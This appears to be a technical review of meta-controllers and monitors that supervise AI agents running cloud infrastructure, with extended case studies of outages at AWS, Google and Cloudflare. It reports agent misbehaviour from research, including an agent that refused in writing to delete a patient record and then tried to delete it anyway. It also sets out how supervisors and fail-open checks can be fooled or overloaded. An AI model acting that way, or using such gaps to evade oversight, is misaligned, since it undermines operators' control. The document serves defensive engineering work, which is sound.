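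Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, describe a similar problem in telephone networks, where changing conditions can invalidate the assumptions behind a previously acceptable decision. They suggest recording and monitoring those assumptions. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the complex controller likewise keeps its authority only while the supporting assumptions hold. For checkout, the meta-controller could measure the connections per copy after each release and suspend the agent's right to scale if the figure has changed. This works only for assumptions that somebody has written down.

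The recoverable region may be impossible to define. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) shows that safe switching is limited by how well designers can describe that region. Engineers can calculate it for an aircraft from the laws of motion and estimate it for database connections, but they have no comparable way to calculate whether customers' orders are correct after an agent has changed three services and a database setting.

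The right choice of simple controller is also unclear. Freezing all changes, the obvious candidate, is unsafe if traffic is rising or the agent is halfway through moving data between databases. An autoscaler can respond to load but can't restore a deleted record.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes adapting such methods to language-model agents as an open question. Yu and colleagues tested seven models, which are now old, on four small tasks. One agent calculated an average correctly, then repeated the calculation until it reached the ten-turn limit. Another refused in writing to delete a patient's record, then read the database and tried to delete the record anyway. Simple supervisors could catch the first failure by counting identical calls and the second by blocking the deletion. The layer the paper proposes intercepted the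 observed failures without interfering in the harmless runs, but it was tested only by simulation on runs that had already been recorded.

A plausible repair based on a wrong diagnosis is the harder case for infrastructure agents, and neither failure was of this kind. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a check for such mistakes in infrastructure changes and compares it with Simplex and related methods, which usually guard formally stated limits. The proposed gate can strictly enforce the procedure a change must go through before it runs. It can only estimate the probability that the change makes sense, and that estimate is only as reliable as its calibration.

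## How do meta-controllers for cloud agents work, and how have they performed?

An agent is easier to supervise if it can propose only a few kinds of change. *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) presents a meta-controller for Kubernetes built on this principle. A planner, which may be a language model or a set of fixed rules, picks one of four repairs. Ordinary code then decides whether to allow the repair and, if so, carries it out. The planner has no credentials for the cluster, so it can't bypass the checks.

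### How ARBITER handles a fault

When a service misses its speed target, ARBITER works through five steps:

1. It condenses its measurements into a short description of the fault. This covers the symptom, the route a slow request took through the services, processor use, the machines involved, recent changes and the permitted actions. In one test, the description recorded that 1% of requests were taking longer than 504 milliseconds, against a target of 300, and that the program version had changed 15 seconds earlier.
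2. The planner reads the description and proposes one action from a fixed list. It can add a copy of a program, give the program a little more processor time, evict a copy so that Kubernetes starts another elsewhere, or restore the previous version. The proposal names a target, a confidence level and a condition for undoing the change.
3. A validator compares the proposal with fixed limits. It refuses actions that aren't on the list, targets the operator has protected, and anything over budget. The budget for one change is one extra copy, a tenth of a processor core or one eviction.
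4. Further checks use the cluster's current state. They block a change that would exceed a resource quota, evict a copy the service can't spare, or add to too many repairs already in progress.
5. An executor records the present number of copies and processor allocation, then changes only the named target. If copies stop being ready to serve requests during the observation period, it restores the recorded state.

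The automatic reversal in the last step applies only to added copies and added processor time. ARBITER doesn't monitor the result of an eviction or of restoring an earlier version, which was the repair used in its main tests.

ARBITER can also hold a plan until somebody approves it. Every plan in the experiments needed approval, but the test software approved any plan that passed the checks, so the results measure the checks without a human reviewer.

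### ARBITER compared with autoscaling

Habibi and Leon-Garcia ran ARBITER on a cluster of four machines, mostly with a demonstration social network of about 25 services. They introduced faults and compared ARBITER, using its rule-based planner, with Kubernetes' autoscaler, running each method five times per fault.

| Fault | ARBITER | Autoscaler |
|---|---|---|
| New release wastes processor time | Restored the old version in all five runs; 400 requests a second | Ran five copies of the faulty version; 400 requests a second |
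| New release only adds delay | Restored the old version in all five runs; 398 requests a second | Did nothing; 183 requests a second |
| Overload in a service behind the entry point | Repaired the right service in all five runs; slowest 1% of requests took over 2.39 s | Never acted on the right service; over 3.12 s |
| Another program overloads the machine | Evicted the affected copy in all five runs; slowest 1% took over 112 s | Could not evict it; over 103 s |

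ARBITER's advantage over the autoscaler was clearest with the release that only added delay. The faulty program waited without using the processor, so the autoscaler, which responded to processor load, was not triggered. The description given to ARBITER's planner included the version change, and ARBITER completed the repair in about 80 seconds. When the release wasted processor time instead, the autoscaler ran more copies of the faulty program, which kept up with demand and matched ARBITER's throughput but left the fault in place.

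An autoscaler can't restore an earlier version, so it is a weak baseline for the two tests with bad releases. A script that undoes any release followed by a slowdown would have been a stronger baseline and might have matched ARBITER on both, though it wouldn't have helped with the other two faults.

A language model planned repairs on the live cluster for only one of the faults, the overload behind the entry point. Anthropic's Sonnet model chose the right service in all five runs, but the slowest 1% of requests took over 4.39 seconds, longer than with the autoscaler. Habibi and Leon-Garcia attribute the delay to the extra time the model took to answer, and they claim only that the model picked the right target. They also claim no speed advantage over the autoscaler for the overloaded machine.

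### What ARBITER's checks refused

The researchers also sent the validator 11 deliberately bad proposals, and it rejected all of them. They included deleting a whole section of the cluster, running an arbitrary command, asking for 99 copies, and text that was not a valid proposal. The test is useful for checking the code but easy to pass. For example, deletion isn't on the list of allowed actions, so the validator would refuse it however plausible the reasons.

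Well-formed proposals are a harder test of safety. The validator allowed 77 of 78 recorded answers from three language models and refused one that asked for three extra copies. Some answers came from early versions of the prompt, one of which did not explain the eviction action. With that version, all three models chose a different repair for a copy on an overloaded machine. They switched to eviction once the researchers added the explanation. The validator refused at most one of the weaker proposals, because a poor repair within the budget passes every check.

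The same case illustrates why an operator might want a language model as the planner. ARBITER's fixed rules gave extra processor time a score of 0.83 and eviction 0.52, although extra time doesn't remove the program that is overloading the machine. With the complete prompt, the models did better than the rules. But this was a single case, and the researchers had written the decisive line of the fault description by hand.

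### A one-copy limit at the checkout

Suppose the shop applies ARBITER's budget to its checkout service. Scaling from ten copies to fifteen now takes an agent five changes instead of one. If the shop also requires two minutes between changes, the fifth new copy starts eight minutes after the first, which leaves time to check whether the first one helped.

ARBITER decides whether to reverse a repair by checking whether copies of the service are ready to serve requests, so a new checkout copy that starts normally and then overloads the database would count as a success. ARBITER records the outcome of each repair, but its rule-based planner doesn't yet use those records, so it could propose a sixth copy after five had made no difference. For checkout, a better trigger for reversal would compare response times before and after each change.

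A limit on each change also doesn't limit the total. If k is the most copies one change can add and g is the minimum gap between changes, then in a period T an agent can add up to

k × (⌊T/g⌋ + 1) copies,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With one copy per change and a two-minute gap, that is 31 copies in an hour, so the shop needs a separate hourly limit. Five copies an hour would leave room for an ordinary repair and stop a runaway one within ten minutes.

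ARBITER has no action for removing copies, so its planner can't reduce checkout to one copy. If an operator added such an action with the same limits, going from ten copies to one would take nine changes and sixteen minutes. The admission rule discussed earlier would allow that cut in a single request.

The drawback is a slow response to a real rush of customers. Doubling the service from ten copies to twenty would take 18 minutes, whereas an autoscaler can add several copies at once. The shop could reasonably leave ordinary growth in demand to the autoscaler and use the agent for faults that extra copies don't fix.

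### Testing a repair before running it

ARBITER limits the size of a change without predicting its effects. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu et al., 2026) describes GuardedAct, which tries to predict them. A language model proposes repairs from a list of five types, such as restarting a program or restoring its configuration. GuardedAct then runs each proposed repair in a sandbox, a simplified copy of the system that replays the last five minutes of measurements, to estimate the effect on other services.

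From the simulation it calculates a blast radius, B. This adds up the nearby services that would slow down or return more errors, giving more weight to busy services and to longer disruption. A score called rollback confidence combines B with how easily the repair can be undone:

confidence = 1 − (B / Bₘₐₓ) × (1 − r).

Bₘₐₓ is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the incident. The value of r ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher for repairs that are easier to undo. GuardedAct runs a repair automatically if its confidence is at least 0.6 and otherwise sends it to a person.

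A restart has an r of 0.1, so if its blast radius is half the maximum, its confidence is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 and it goes to a person. Restoring a configuration has an r of 0.9. Its confidence is always at least 0.9, so GuardedAct will run it automatically even if the simulation predicts damage to every nearby service. The formula also compares repairs only with one another, so a harmful restart can pass because another proposal is worse. An absolute limit on B would fix both problems.

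*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from records of past repairs to estimate three risks for each candidate repair: how widely it would affect other services, how likely an attempt to undo it is to fail, and how much five predictive models disagree about its outcome. The system rejects any repair that exceeds the limit for even one of these risks, so a repair that would affect too many services is rejected even if it would be easy to undo. It ranks the remaining repairs by expected success, then decides whether to run the best one or ask a person. It can also wait for more evidence or do nothing.

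In one test, a network failure cut off a payment service. The usual repair was a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress. The system scored the restart 0.59 for how hard it would be to undo, just above the limit of 0.55, and rejected it. It instead ran a repair that let existing connections finish, and the service recovered in 52 seconds.

Both teams introduced faults into demonstration applications and compared their systems with a runbook, which prescribes one repair for each type of fault, and with a language model acting unchecked.

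| | GuardedAct | Risk-constrained method |
|---|---|---|
| Test application | Social network, 30 running copies | Train Ticket, 41 services |
| Faults | Five types, 500 trials | 11 types, 1,664 incidents for training and testing |
| Success, new method | 87.4% | 78.6% |
| Success, runbook | 66.0% | 76.1% |
| Success, unchecked model | 64.0% | 72.4% |
| Harm, new method | 5.2% | 11.2% |
| Harm, runbook | 19.8% | 18.3% |
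| Harm, unchecked model | 25.6% | 21.4% |
| Sent to a person | 35.0% | 36.5% |

The harm rates in the two columns are not comparable, because Cai and colleagues count previously healthy services that get worse after a repair, while Dai and colleagues count repairs that fail or make the incident worse.

### How much of the improvement comes from the checks?

Cai and colleagues also tested the language model with the list of five repairs but no sandbox. The list alone cut harm from 25.6% to 14.2%, more than half of GuardedAct's total reduction, and raised success from 64% to 78%, without taking up anyone's time.

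The sandbox and confidence threshold reduced the harm rate further, to 5.2%, but people then had to review 35% of the actions. Reviewing a random 35% and preventing all the harm in them would have reduced the rate only to about 9.2%, so the checks seem reasonably good at picking out the risky repairs.

The reported delay is less convincing because it leaves almost no time for human review. Average recovery took 61.4 seconds with GuardedAct and 52.6 seconds without the sandbox, and the 8.2-second simulation accounts for nearly all of the difference. If each of the 35% had waited five minutes for a person, the average would have risen by another 105 seconds.

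Two of GuardedAct's other results are hard to reconcile. Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.3 raised recovery to 94%, with only 5% of actions going to people. Yet in a separate test, removing the threshold cut recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points. The remaining 5% of actions could hardly cause such a large drop. Until someone explains this, the size of the threshold's benefit is uncertain.

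Dai and colleagues adjusted several methods to send about 34% of cases to people, which made the comparison fairer. At that rate, their system had a harm rate of 11.4%, compared with 13.8% for the best of the other methods, which combines all risks into one budget. This is decent evidence for keeping the risks separate.

The system's success rate is harder to interpret because it includes incidents that people resolved. The runbook resolved 76.1% with no human help, only 2.5 percentage points less than the system. The paper doesn't make clear what the harm rate is a share of. If it is a share of the repairs the system ran itself, the fall from the runbook's 18.3% to the system's 11.2% is a large improvement. If it is a share of all decisions, at least 11.2 / 63.5, or about 18%, of the system's own repairs were harmful, and it was barely safer than the runbook when it acted.

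The system also exceeded its limits on harmful repairs, with a rate of 11.2% against a limit of 10% and 7.8% against a limit of 5%. At the 5% limit, it had to send 48% of cases to people. The researchers acknowledge that the method gives no formal guarantee, since it relies on past records covering the situations it will meet.

The meta-controller also asks for help less often when engineers are busy. At an on-call load of 0.8, it sent only 2.8% of cases to a person. This protects the engineers' time, but risky repairs are just as risky when engineers are busy. An operator could instead have the system postpone those repairs, at least where the service can tolerate the wait.

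*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) argues that claims about such agents are largely unfalsifiable, because operations has no equivalent of the test suites that coding agents use. It proposes introducing known faults and scoring the agent's response. The tests of all three systems partly meet this standard. But each test used faults the researchers had chosen, on small clusters with no real customers, so the percentages may not carry over to a company's own systems.

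### Rate limits and circuit breakers

A repair that meets all these standards can still do harm if an agent repeats it many times. Rate limits and budgets restrict repetition directly. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents for running networks and computer systems, covers limits on tool calls, text, time and the risk of a forbidden change. It also lists conditions for stopping before a budget runs out, such as missing evidence or observations that keep contradicting one another. These stopping conditions are valuable because they can stop an agent before it has done anything wrong.

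A limit can prevent an overrun only if the controller checks it before the action. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, notes that several common guards check spending only after a call has gone out. Each session can therefore exceed its limit once. That is tolerable when the only cost is a language model's fee, but not when the call is a write action such as a deletion.

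Podala Narasimha proposes a circuit breaker that trips after repeated failed repairs and hands the incident to a person. Deciding what counts as a failure is the hard part. If the breaker counts only requests that return an error, it will never trip on an agent that keeps adding useless copies, because each request succeeds.

Meta-controllers can also look for repetitive behaviour. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tests rules that stop an agent when it loops or stays in the same state for five steps. On recorded runs of a coding agent, the rules caught 95.5% of failing runs, on average about a third of the way through. Of the runs the rules would have stopped, 85.9% were failing.

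Those figures are less impressive than they sound, because the reported lift, which normally means the improvement over choosing runs at random, is only 1.02. Around 84% of all runs must have been failing, so stopping every run would have been right almost as often. A stricter setting produced no false alarms and caught 11.3% of failures. That setting would suit an automatic breaker, as long as the operator doesn't rely on it to catch most problems.

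Stopping an infrastructure agent may also leave a repair unfinished. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that circuit breakers keep services available by giving up on completing tasks, and that budgets need careful tuning.

### Reducing autonomy in stages

An operator can reduce this cost by restricting the agent gradually. *The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes an error budget for an agent's decisions:

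error budget = (1 − target success rate) × number of decisions.

If the target is 99% correct decisions, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions has an error budget of ten mistakes. The operator can let the agent do more alone while plenty of the budget remains, and send more decisions to people as it runs down. This sensibly ties autonomy to the agent's record, but a plain count gives the same weight to deleting the checkout service as to adding an unnecessary copy of a service. An operator would need to weight mistakes by severity and forbid the actions that would cause the worst ones.

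Meta has built a staged controller for a different job. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes a system that decides whether stored data is personal. A field named "age" might hold a customer's age or the time a temporary file has existed. An automated process keeps trying to improve the instructions for the language model that classifies such fields, and a controller supervises that process through five states:

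- Observing, while it gathers measurements
- Maintaining, while improvement continues normally
- Conserving, when gains slow down
- Pausing, when quality is in doubt
- Diagnosing, when the labels or categories themselves seem to be at fault

The controller can return from Pausing to the earlier states if quality recovers. It can't leave Diagnosing by itself, so a person has to take over. Its oscillation detector stops the process when the process keeps switching between two sets of instructions without improving. According to Meta, each stop saves thousands of classification calls. Meta doesn't report how often the controller stops a process that would have improved.

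These stages could organise the limits suggested earlier for the checkout agent that keeps adding and removing five copies. In Maintaining, the agent could make one change every two minutes. After two changes with no benefit, the controller would move to Conserving and allow one change every ten minutes. A third reversal would lead to Pausing, in which the agent could still read measurements but not make changes. If the problem returned, the controller would move to Diagnosing and call an engineer.

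When Meta's controller pauses the search for better instructions, the existing classifier keeps working, but when a controller pauses a repair, customers may still be unable to pay. A shop would therefore need a person or a simpler controller ready to take over at the Pausing stage. Meta mentions early experiments in overseeing agents with these techniques but reports no results.

### AI agents as supervisors

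Budgets and counters work only for problems that somebody anticipated. A second language model could in principle notice unforeseen ones, such as a repair that contradicts the evidence for it. The best measurement of this so far comes from *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), in which models supervised agents that handled refunds, cancellations and stock records in a simulated online retailer's back office.

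Each supervisor followed an agent's run without knowing whether the run would fail, and could replace one action before it took effect. It was consulted only before irreversible actions, such as refunds. The researchers then restored the simulation to that point and ran it five times with the replacement and five times with the original action. They used the difference in success to measure how much the intervention helped, and deducted five percentage points for every interruption.

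Five supervisors each monitored 87 runs, 62 failed and 25 successful. The top two were statistically tied, and one of them was a small open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GPT-6.1 Sol was the weakest, although it was among the best at finding and correcting the decisive mistake after a run had ended. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 percentage points lower as a live supervisor than at this after-the-fact task. Operators therefore shouldn't choose a supervisor by how well it explains past incidents.

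False alarms can accumulate over a long task. Runs in this test averaged 17 points where the supervisor could intervene. If a supervisor wrongly objected at 2% of such points, independently each time, it would interrupt about 29% of runs of that length in which nothing was wrong (1 − 0.98¹⁷). Supervision also requires a separate model call at every point. Cloud repairs may have fewer such points, but no comparable test on a live cluster has established how well models supervise them.

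More ambitious designs have less evidence behind them. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Kubernetes platform in which a shadow agent, running on a different model, re-evaluates another agent's actions. If the shadow agent raises a critical alert, a governing agent cuts off the monitored agent's outgoing network traffic. The paper calls this a "millisecond kill-switch" but reports no timings for it.

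Software can probably add a network rule in milliseconds, but a language model takes longer to decide whether the rule is necessary. In ARBITER's tests, a single answer took 2.3 to 4.2 seconds on average, depending on the model. The shadow agent can either delay each action by that long or let it proceed and risk objecting too late.

In *Meta-Governance Architectures for Multi-Agent System Safety, Alignment, Governance, and Security*, Joshi, Shukla and colleagues claim intervention in under a second and 100% compliance with safety-critical policies, based on what they call deployment scenarios in finance, healthcare and pharmaceuticals, with more than 100 agents. Their later paper, *Meta-Governance of Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), reports that in controlled simulations a platform with 16 governance agents enforced policies in under a tenth of a second, detected over 97% of attacks and kept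 compliance above 99% with up to 1,000 agents.

The speed is plausible if the platform checks written rules, since Fatmi's prototype took about two milliseconds to do so, but it would be surprising if a language model judged each action. The compliance figures don't show whether the permitted actions were right. To show that such a platform prevents harm, its developers would need to report how many damaging actions it stopped, how many useful ones it blocked, and how both numbers compare with those for simple rules.

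### When the supervisor makes the same mistake

A supervising model helps only if it detects mistakes that the agent misses. If the agent gets a share p of repairs wrong, and the supervisor accepts a wrong repair with probability q, then the share of all repairs that are wrong and still go ahead is p × q.

Suppose 10% of the agent's proposed repairs would do harm. A supervisor that accepts a fifth of these mistakes reduces harmful repairs to 2% of all proposals. But if both models read the same misleading log line, the supervisor might accept four fifths of the mistakes, and the figure would be 8%. A supervisor's average accuracy can hide this problem, because the share of mistakes it accepts depends on the agent it supervises and the evidence they share.

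In ARBITER, for example, three models received the same prompt, which described the available repairs incompletely, and all three missed the better repair. A fourth model reviewing their answers with the same description could easily have agreed with them. The three models came from one developer, but correcting the description changed every answer, which suggests that the missing information mattered more than the choice of model.

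Meta found a similar problem when it scored its classifier against labels that the same model had produced earlier. The classifier appeared to improve, but a comparison with human-reviewed labels showed that it had drifted from the policy. Meta now has a different model judge each case in three ways and takes the majority vote. This should reduce the influence of any one wording, but the three votes can still share that model's errors.

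Using a different model for the supervisor is therefore a useful precaution, but giving it different evidence is probably more important. The shop's supervisor should read the number of open connections from the database itself, not from the agent's summary, so that it could notice the database was full even if the agent had blamed a rise in demand. A persuasive log line can't change fixed rules, so they remain the better choice for limits that somebody can state exactly.

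Operators can also give the supervisor less authority than the agent has. In Canale and Soulis's test, a supervisor could replace an action, so a mistaken intervention could ruin a run that would have succeeded. If the supervisor can only delay an action or ask for help, and can never approve something the rules forbid, most of its mistakes will cause delays instead of new damage, although delays during an outage are also harmful.

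## What happens when controllers conflict or the meta-controller fails?

Limiting individual actions does little to stop two controllers from working against each other within those limits. The AWS outage of October 2025 is a well-documented example, though it involved no AI agent. Copies of the same program interfered with one another, removed the network address of a central database service and then could not restore it.

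### How AWS lost the address of DynamoDB

Many AWS customers and many of AWS's own services depend on the database DynamoDB. To reach it, a program looks up DynamoDB's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numerical address of a load balancer, a device that spreads requests over many servers. Each region has hundreds of load balancers, and AWS constantly updates their DNS records as it adds capacity or steers traffic away from faults.

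Two programs do this work, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists them and the share of traffic each should get. The DNS Enactor applies the plan in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three Enactors run independently in separate parts of the region so updates continue if one fails.

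Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, published an automatic transcript of a talk in which Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained how the Enactors share the work. Each must hold a lock before it changes a name, and one that fails to get the lock waits and tries again. Usually they all lose about equally often. On 19 October one Enactor lost several times in a row and fell far behind. With the plan numbers Howard made up for illustration, and the letters A and B for the two Enactors, the sequence was roughly this:

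1. Enactor A picks up plan 110, checks that it is newer than the plan in force, and begins its slow progress through the names.
2. The Planner keeps writing plans. Enactor B applies plan 145 to every name and starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 145.
3. A gets the lock for DynamoDB's main name in the region. It doesn't repeat its check, so it replaces plan 145 with plan 110.
4. B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because of its age, although that plan is now in force.

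At 11:48 pm Pacific time, the name stopped returning any addresses. This was a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order.

The next plan should have repaired the damage within moments. However, each update also wrote a rollback record pointing to the previous plan, so that engineers could return to it quickly. The update and the record were written in one transaction, so either both took effect or neither did. With plan 110 gone, there was no previous plan to point to. The code could not handle that, so no Enactor could apply any new plan.

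Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argues that this was the real fault, since anyone who deleted the active record by hand would have caused the same outage. The Enactor could have copied the missing plan's name into the rollback record and continued. This is a persuasive explanation of why the outage lasted, and Howard also said that AWS would otherwise have recovered very quickly. AWS's explanations do not cover why the code needed the old plan to exist.

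### What engineers had to do, and what AWS changed

AWS's engineers traced the outage to DNS in 50 minutes. One team alone received hundreds of alarms, and it took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. The records had long random identifiers that were hard for tired people to compare. Many of the emergency tools relied on the Enactor, so the engineers repaired some of those tools first. They restored the DNS records at 2:25 am, and customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as saved copies of the empty DNS answer expired.

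By 5:38 am AWS had also switched off the Planner and the Enactors in every other region, because the same sequence could have occurred anywhere. This was safe for a while because DNS records stay the same when no program changes them, and DynamoDB adds capacity long before it needs it.

AWS has since turned the automation back on. Howard said in his later talk that AWS had a tested fix on 22 October, installed it in the first region on 24 October and had the automation running in all regions by 28 October. However, InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* reported in November 2025 that AWS had not yet dealt with the race, and as of September 2026 AWS's written summary still described the automation as disabled.

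To test the fix, the team built a mathematical model of the system and found that the original design was correct, but small changes over the years had introduced the race. A model made at the design stage would therefore have missed the race, as Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog on software failures, points out. Later changes to a supervisor could similarly undermine the mathematical guarantees discussed earlier.

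### Two autoscalers that undo each other's work

The three Enactors had the same goal, but controllers can also have goals that conflict. Suppose two autoscalers control the number of copies of a checkout service while customers send 1,000 requests a second. One keeps pages fast by allowing each copy at most 80 requests a second, so it needs 13 copies (1,000 / 80 = 12.5, rounded up). The other protects the database, which accepts at most 500 connections. Each copy opens 45 connections, so this autoscaler allows only 11 copies (500 / 45 = 11.1, rounded down). If the two take turns setting the number, it alternates between 13 and 11 for as long as demand stays at this level.

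Both autoscalers are working correctly, but no number of copies meets both goals, so better timing would not help. Someone has to decide which goal takes priority or find another fix. If each copy could manage with 38 connections, 13 copies would need only 494, and both goals could be met.

Autoscalers with the same goal can also oscillate. Suppose checkout has 10 copies and needs 14. Both autoscalers measure a shortage of four, and each adds four, which makes 18. Both then measure a surplus of four, and each removes four. If x is the number of copies, the next number is

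x + 2 × (14 − x) = 28 − x,

so 10 leads to 18 and 18 leads back to 10. With three such autoscalers, the error would double at every step. If each of the two corrected only half the gap, they would reach 14 at once, but either one alone would then respond slowly whenever the other was out of action.

The same pattern can occur between an agent and an autoscaler, or between controllers in other fields. Belter and Głąbowski describe mobile networks in which separately developed control programs change the same settings for different purposes. Most existing remedies are fixed rules that suppress one program's action or undo it after performance has dropped.

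In a cluster, an admission webhook (an outside program that the API server calls when handling a request) may add a label that another controller keeps removing. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends searching the audit log for fields that are repeatedly changed and changed back. A meta-controller could run that search continuously and pause either the webhook or the controller.

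### Remedies, and how each can fail

The simplest remedy is to let only one program write each setting. The two autoscalers would send their proposals to it, and it would choose a number. But if that program stops, nothing else can scale checkout. AWS ran three Enactors to avoid this weakness. The rule also doesn't prevent conflicts over a resource that different settings share. One program might scale checkout and another the search service, each within its own limit, and together they could still use up the database's connections.

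A lock lets several programs write as long as they take turns. It needs an expiry time, or a program that crashed would hold it forever. But a slow program may then keep writing after its lock has expired. The Enactors avoided this by confirming, within each transaction, that they still held the lock. According to Howard, the lock worked properly in October. Yet waiting for it made plan 110 so old, because a lock keeps writes from overlapping but does not ensure that a waiting program's decision is still right.

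Other AWS services store their locks in DynamoDB, but the system for repairing DynamoDB could not, so its engineers built its lock out of DNS records.

Version checks deal with old decisions directly. If v is the number of the plan an Enactor wants to apply and c the number of the plan in force, the transaction should succeed only if

v > c.

Plan 110 would have failed this check against plan 145. AWS compared the two plans' ages before the wait instead of in the transaction itself. But a strict check would also block a deliberate return to plan 110 unless the Planner reissued it under a new number, and a slow program may fail the check repeatedly on a busy record.

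A version check also covers only the stored record, not the measurements behind a decision. One of the two autoscalers could read the new number of copies, 14, pass the check, and still add four more because its load figures were a minute old.

Priority rules settle conflicts between goals. If protecting the database comes first, checkout stays at 11 copies and its pages load slowly, which is better than an overloaded database. A faulty reading in the controller with priority is dangerous, however. If its connection counter sticks at a high value, it will keep removing copies, and the rule prevents the other autoscaler from restoring them. A minimum number of copies that binds both autoscalers would limit the damage.

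### When the supervisor's data is wrong

A meta-controller can apply such rules across a whole system, but it depends on measurements, as the controllers do. Misleading measurements caused a failure later in the AWS outage. AWS's Network Load Balancer service has a health checker that takes machines out of use when they seem faulty. During the recovery, new machines went into service before their network settings had arrived. They alternately failed and passed checks, so the checker kept removing and restoring capacity that was mostly healthy. The extra work slowed the checks and triggered an automatic failover, which removed more capacity. Engineers switched off the failover at 9:36 am, almost three hours after monitoring had detected the problem, and the connection errors stopped.

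AWS announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove during a failover. Suppose a load balancer has twelve machines and may remove at most three. If its health checker malfunctions, at least nine machines stay in service. But if six machines are actually broken, three of them will keep receiving customers' requests. I think that is usually the better risk to take, because a checker that can remove healthy machines without limit can turn a small fault into a complete outage.

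Wrong data can be harder to handle than missing data. AWS had designed its Support Center to bypass a system that holds account details if that system failed to respond. During the outage the system did respond, but with invalid data, and customers could not open support cases. A meta-controller needs a similar bypass for missing data, and it also needs to check whether the data it receives is plausible. If it reads zero database connections while orders are going through, for example, it should stop relying on that source and call a person.

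### One wrong rule, everywhere at once

When a central supervisor applies an operator's rules everywhere, a mistake in one rule can affect everything it supervises. On 12 June 2025, many of Google's cloud services began rejecting requests. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), which reproduces Google's report, traces the failure to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. Engineers had released a new version region by region, but its faulty code would run only when a certain kind of policy arrived. A policy of that kind later arrived with fields mistakenly left blank. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

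The gradual release gave little protection because it did not include the policy that triggered the fault. Google promised to roll out such data in stages in future, with time to detect problems.

An emergency stop can itself cause an outage. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, has a kill switch for disabling misbehaving rules (Cloudflare, 2025). On 5 December 2025, engineers used it to turn off an internal testing tool. They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had ever used the switch on a rule that runs another set of rules, as this one did. A years-old bug then made servers return errors instead of web pages. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

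Both companies had spread a change everywhere within seconds. By May 2026 Cloudflare was releasing most of its configuration changes in stages and reversing them automatically if measurements got worse. Staged release suits a meta-controller's rules well, but a command to stop a dangerous agent can't wait for it. Howard described the same dilemma with DNS updates. A separate fast route for emergencies is rarely used, so nobody knows whether it will work. A single route for everything is tested constantly but has to be fast enough for the worst case. An operator can reduce the problem by regularly using the stop command on one agent at a time, and on every type of action the agent can take.

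### Should actions go ahead when the supervisor is down?

When a meta-controller stops responding, the system can either block every action that needs the meta-controller's approval (fail closed) or let those actions through (fail open). Kubernetes' webhooks fail closed by default.

The better choice depends on the action. Let p be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, h the harm it would do, and b the loss from holding back a useful action. If the meta-controller would have caught the harmful ones, blocking is better when

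p × h > (1 − p) × b.

If one proposal in ten is harmful, blocking is better when the harm would be more than nine times the loss from waiting. Deleting a database easily meets that condition, but adding one copy of the checkout service probably doesn't, especially during an outage, when the loss from waiting is large because customers can't pay.

iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, a training exercise for Kubernetes, recommends failing open unless the operator can prove that the checker is more reliable than whatever it protects. That is reasonable for routine policies, such as a required label. It is poor advice for an agent with permission to delete things, because the agent is likely to be busiest during an outage, when the checker is also most likely to be down. An attacker in control of the agent would also have a reason to overload the checker.

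Google likewise promised that Service Control would fail open. Failing open does little harm for quotas, since a few customers may exceed their allowance for an hour, but it would be a serious mistake for the check on who is sending a request.

An operator can lower b by blocking only the agent. Kubernetes lets operators restrict a webhook to requests that meet stated conditions, so the check could apply only to agents' accounts. Engineers could then still make repairs by hand, and the built-in controllers could replace crashed copies. According to Kubernetes' guidance, a broader check can also delay redirecting traffic when a data centre fails, because the cluster must update many records and the webhook inspects every update.

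Cloudflare tries a third option, which it calls "fail stale", before either of these. If a new configuration is unreadable, the software keeps using the last one that worked. This is a good way for a meta-controller to treat rules, which are usually still valid an hour later, but not measurements, since an hour-old count of database connections is useless for deciding whether to add copies.

Any of these fallback states may be safe only until something else changes. In July 2025, part of a Google network lost contact with its control device and failed open, at first without affecting customers. Eleven minutes after engineers found the cause, a change in the network's layout sent traffic over too few links and data began to be lost, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident*. Operators should therefore limit how long a system can run without its supervisor.

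### When the blocked action is the repair

Failing closed is most dangerous when the meta-controller blocks its own recovery. Suppose a webhook must approve every new program in the cluster, and the machine it runs on breaks. Kubernetes tries to start the webhook on another machine, but that requires the webhook's approval, so it never starts. Two webhooks that check each other can also prevent each other from restarting if both stop at once. The Kubernetes documentation recommends exempting the part of the cluster where the webhook runs. If this wasn't done, an engineer can delete the webhook's registration so that the API server stops consulting it.

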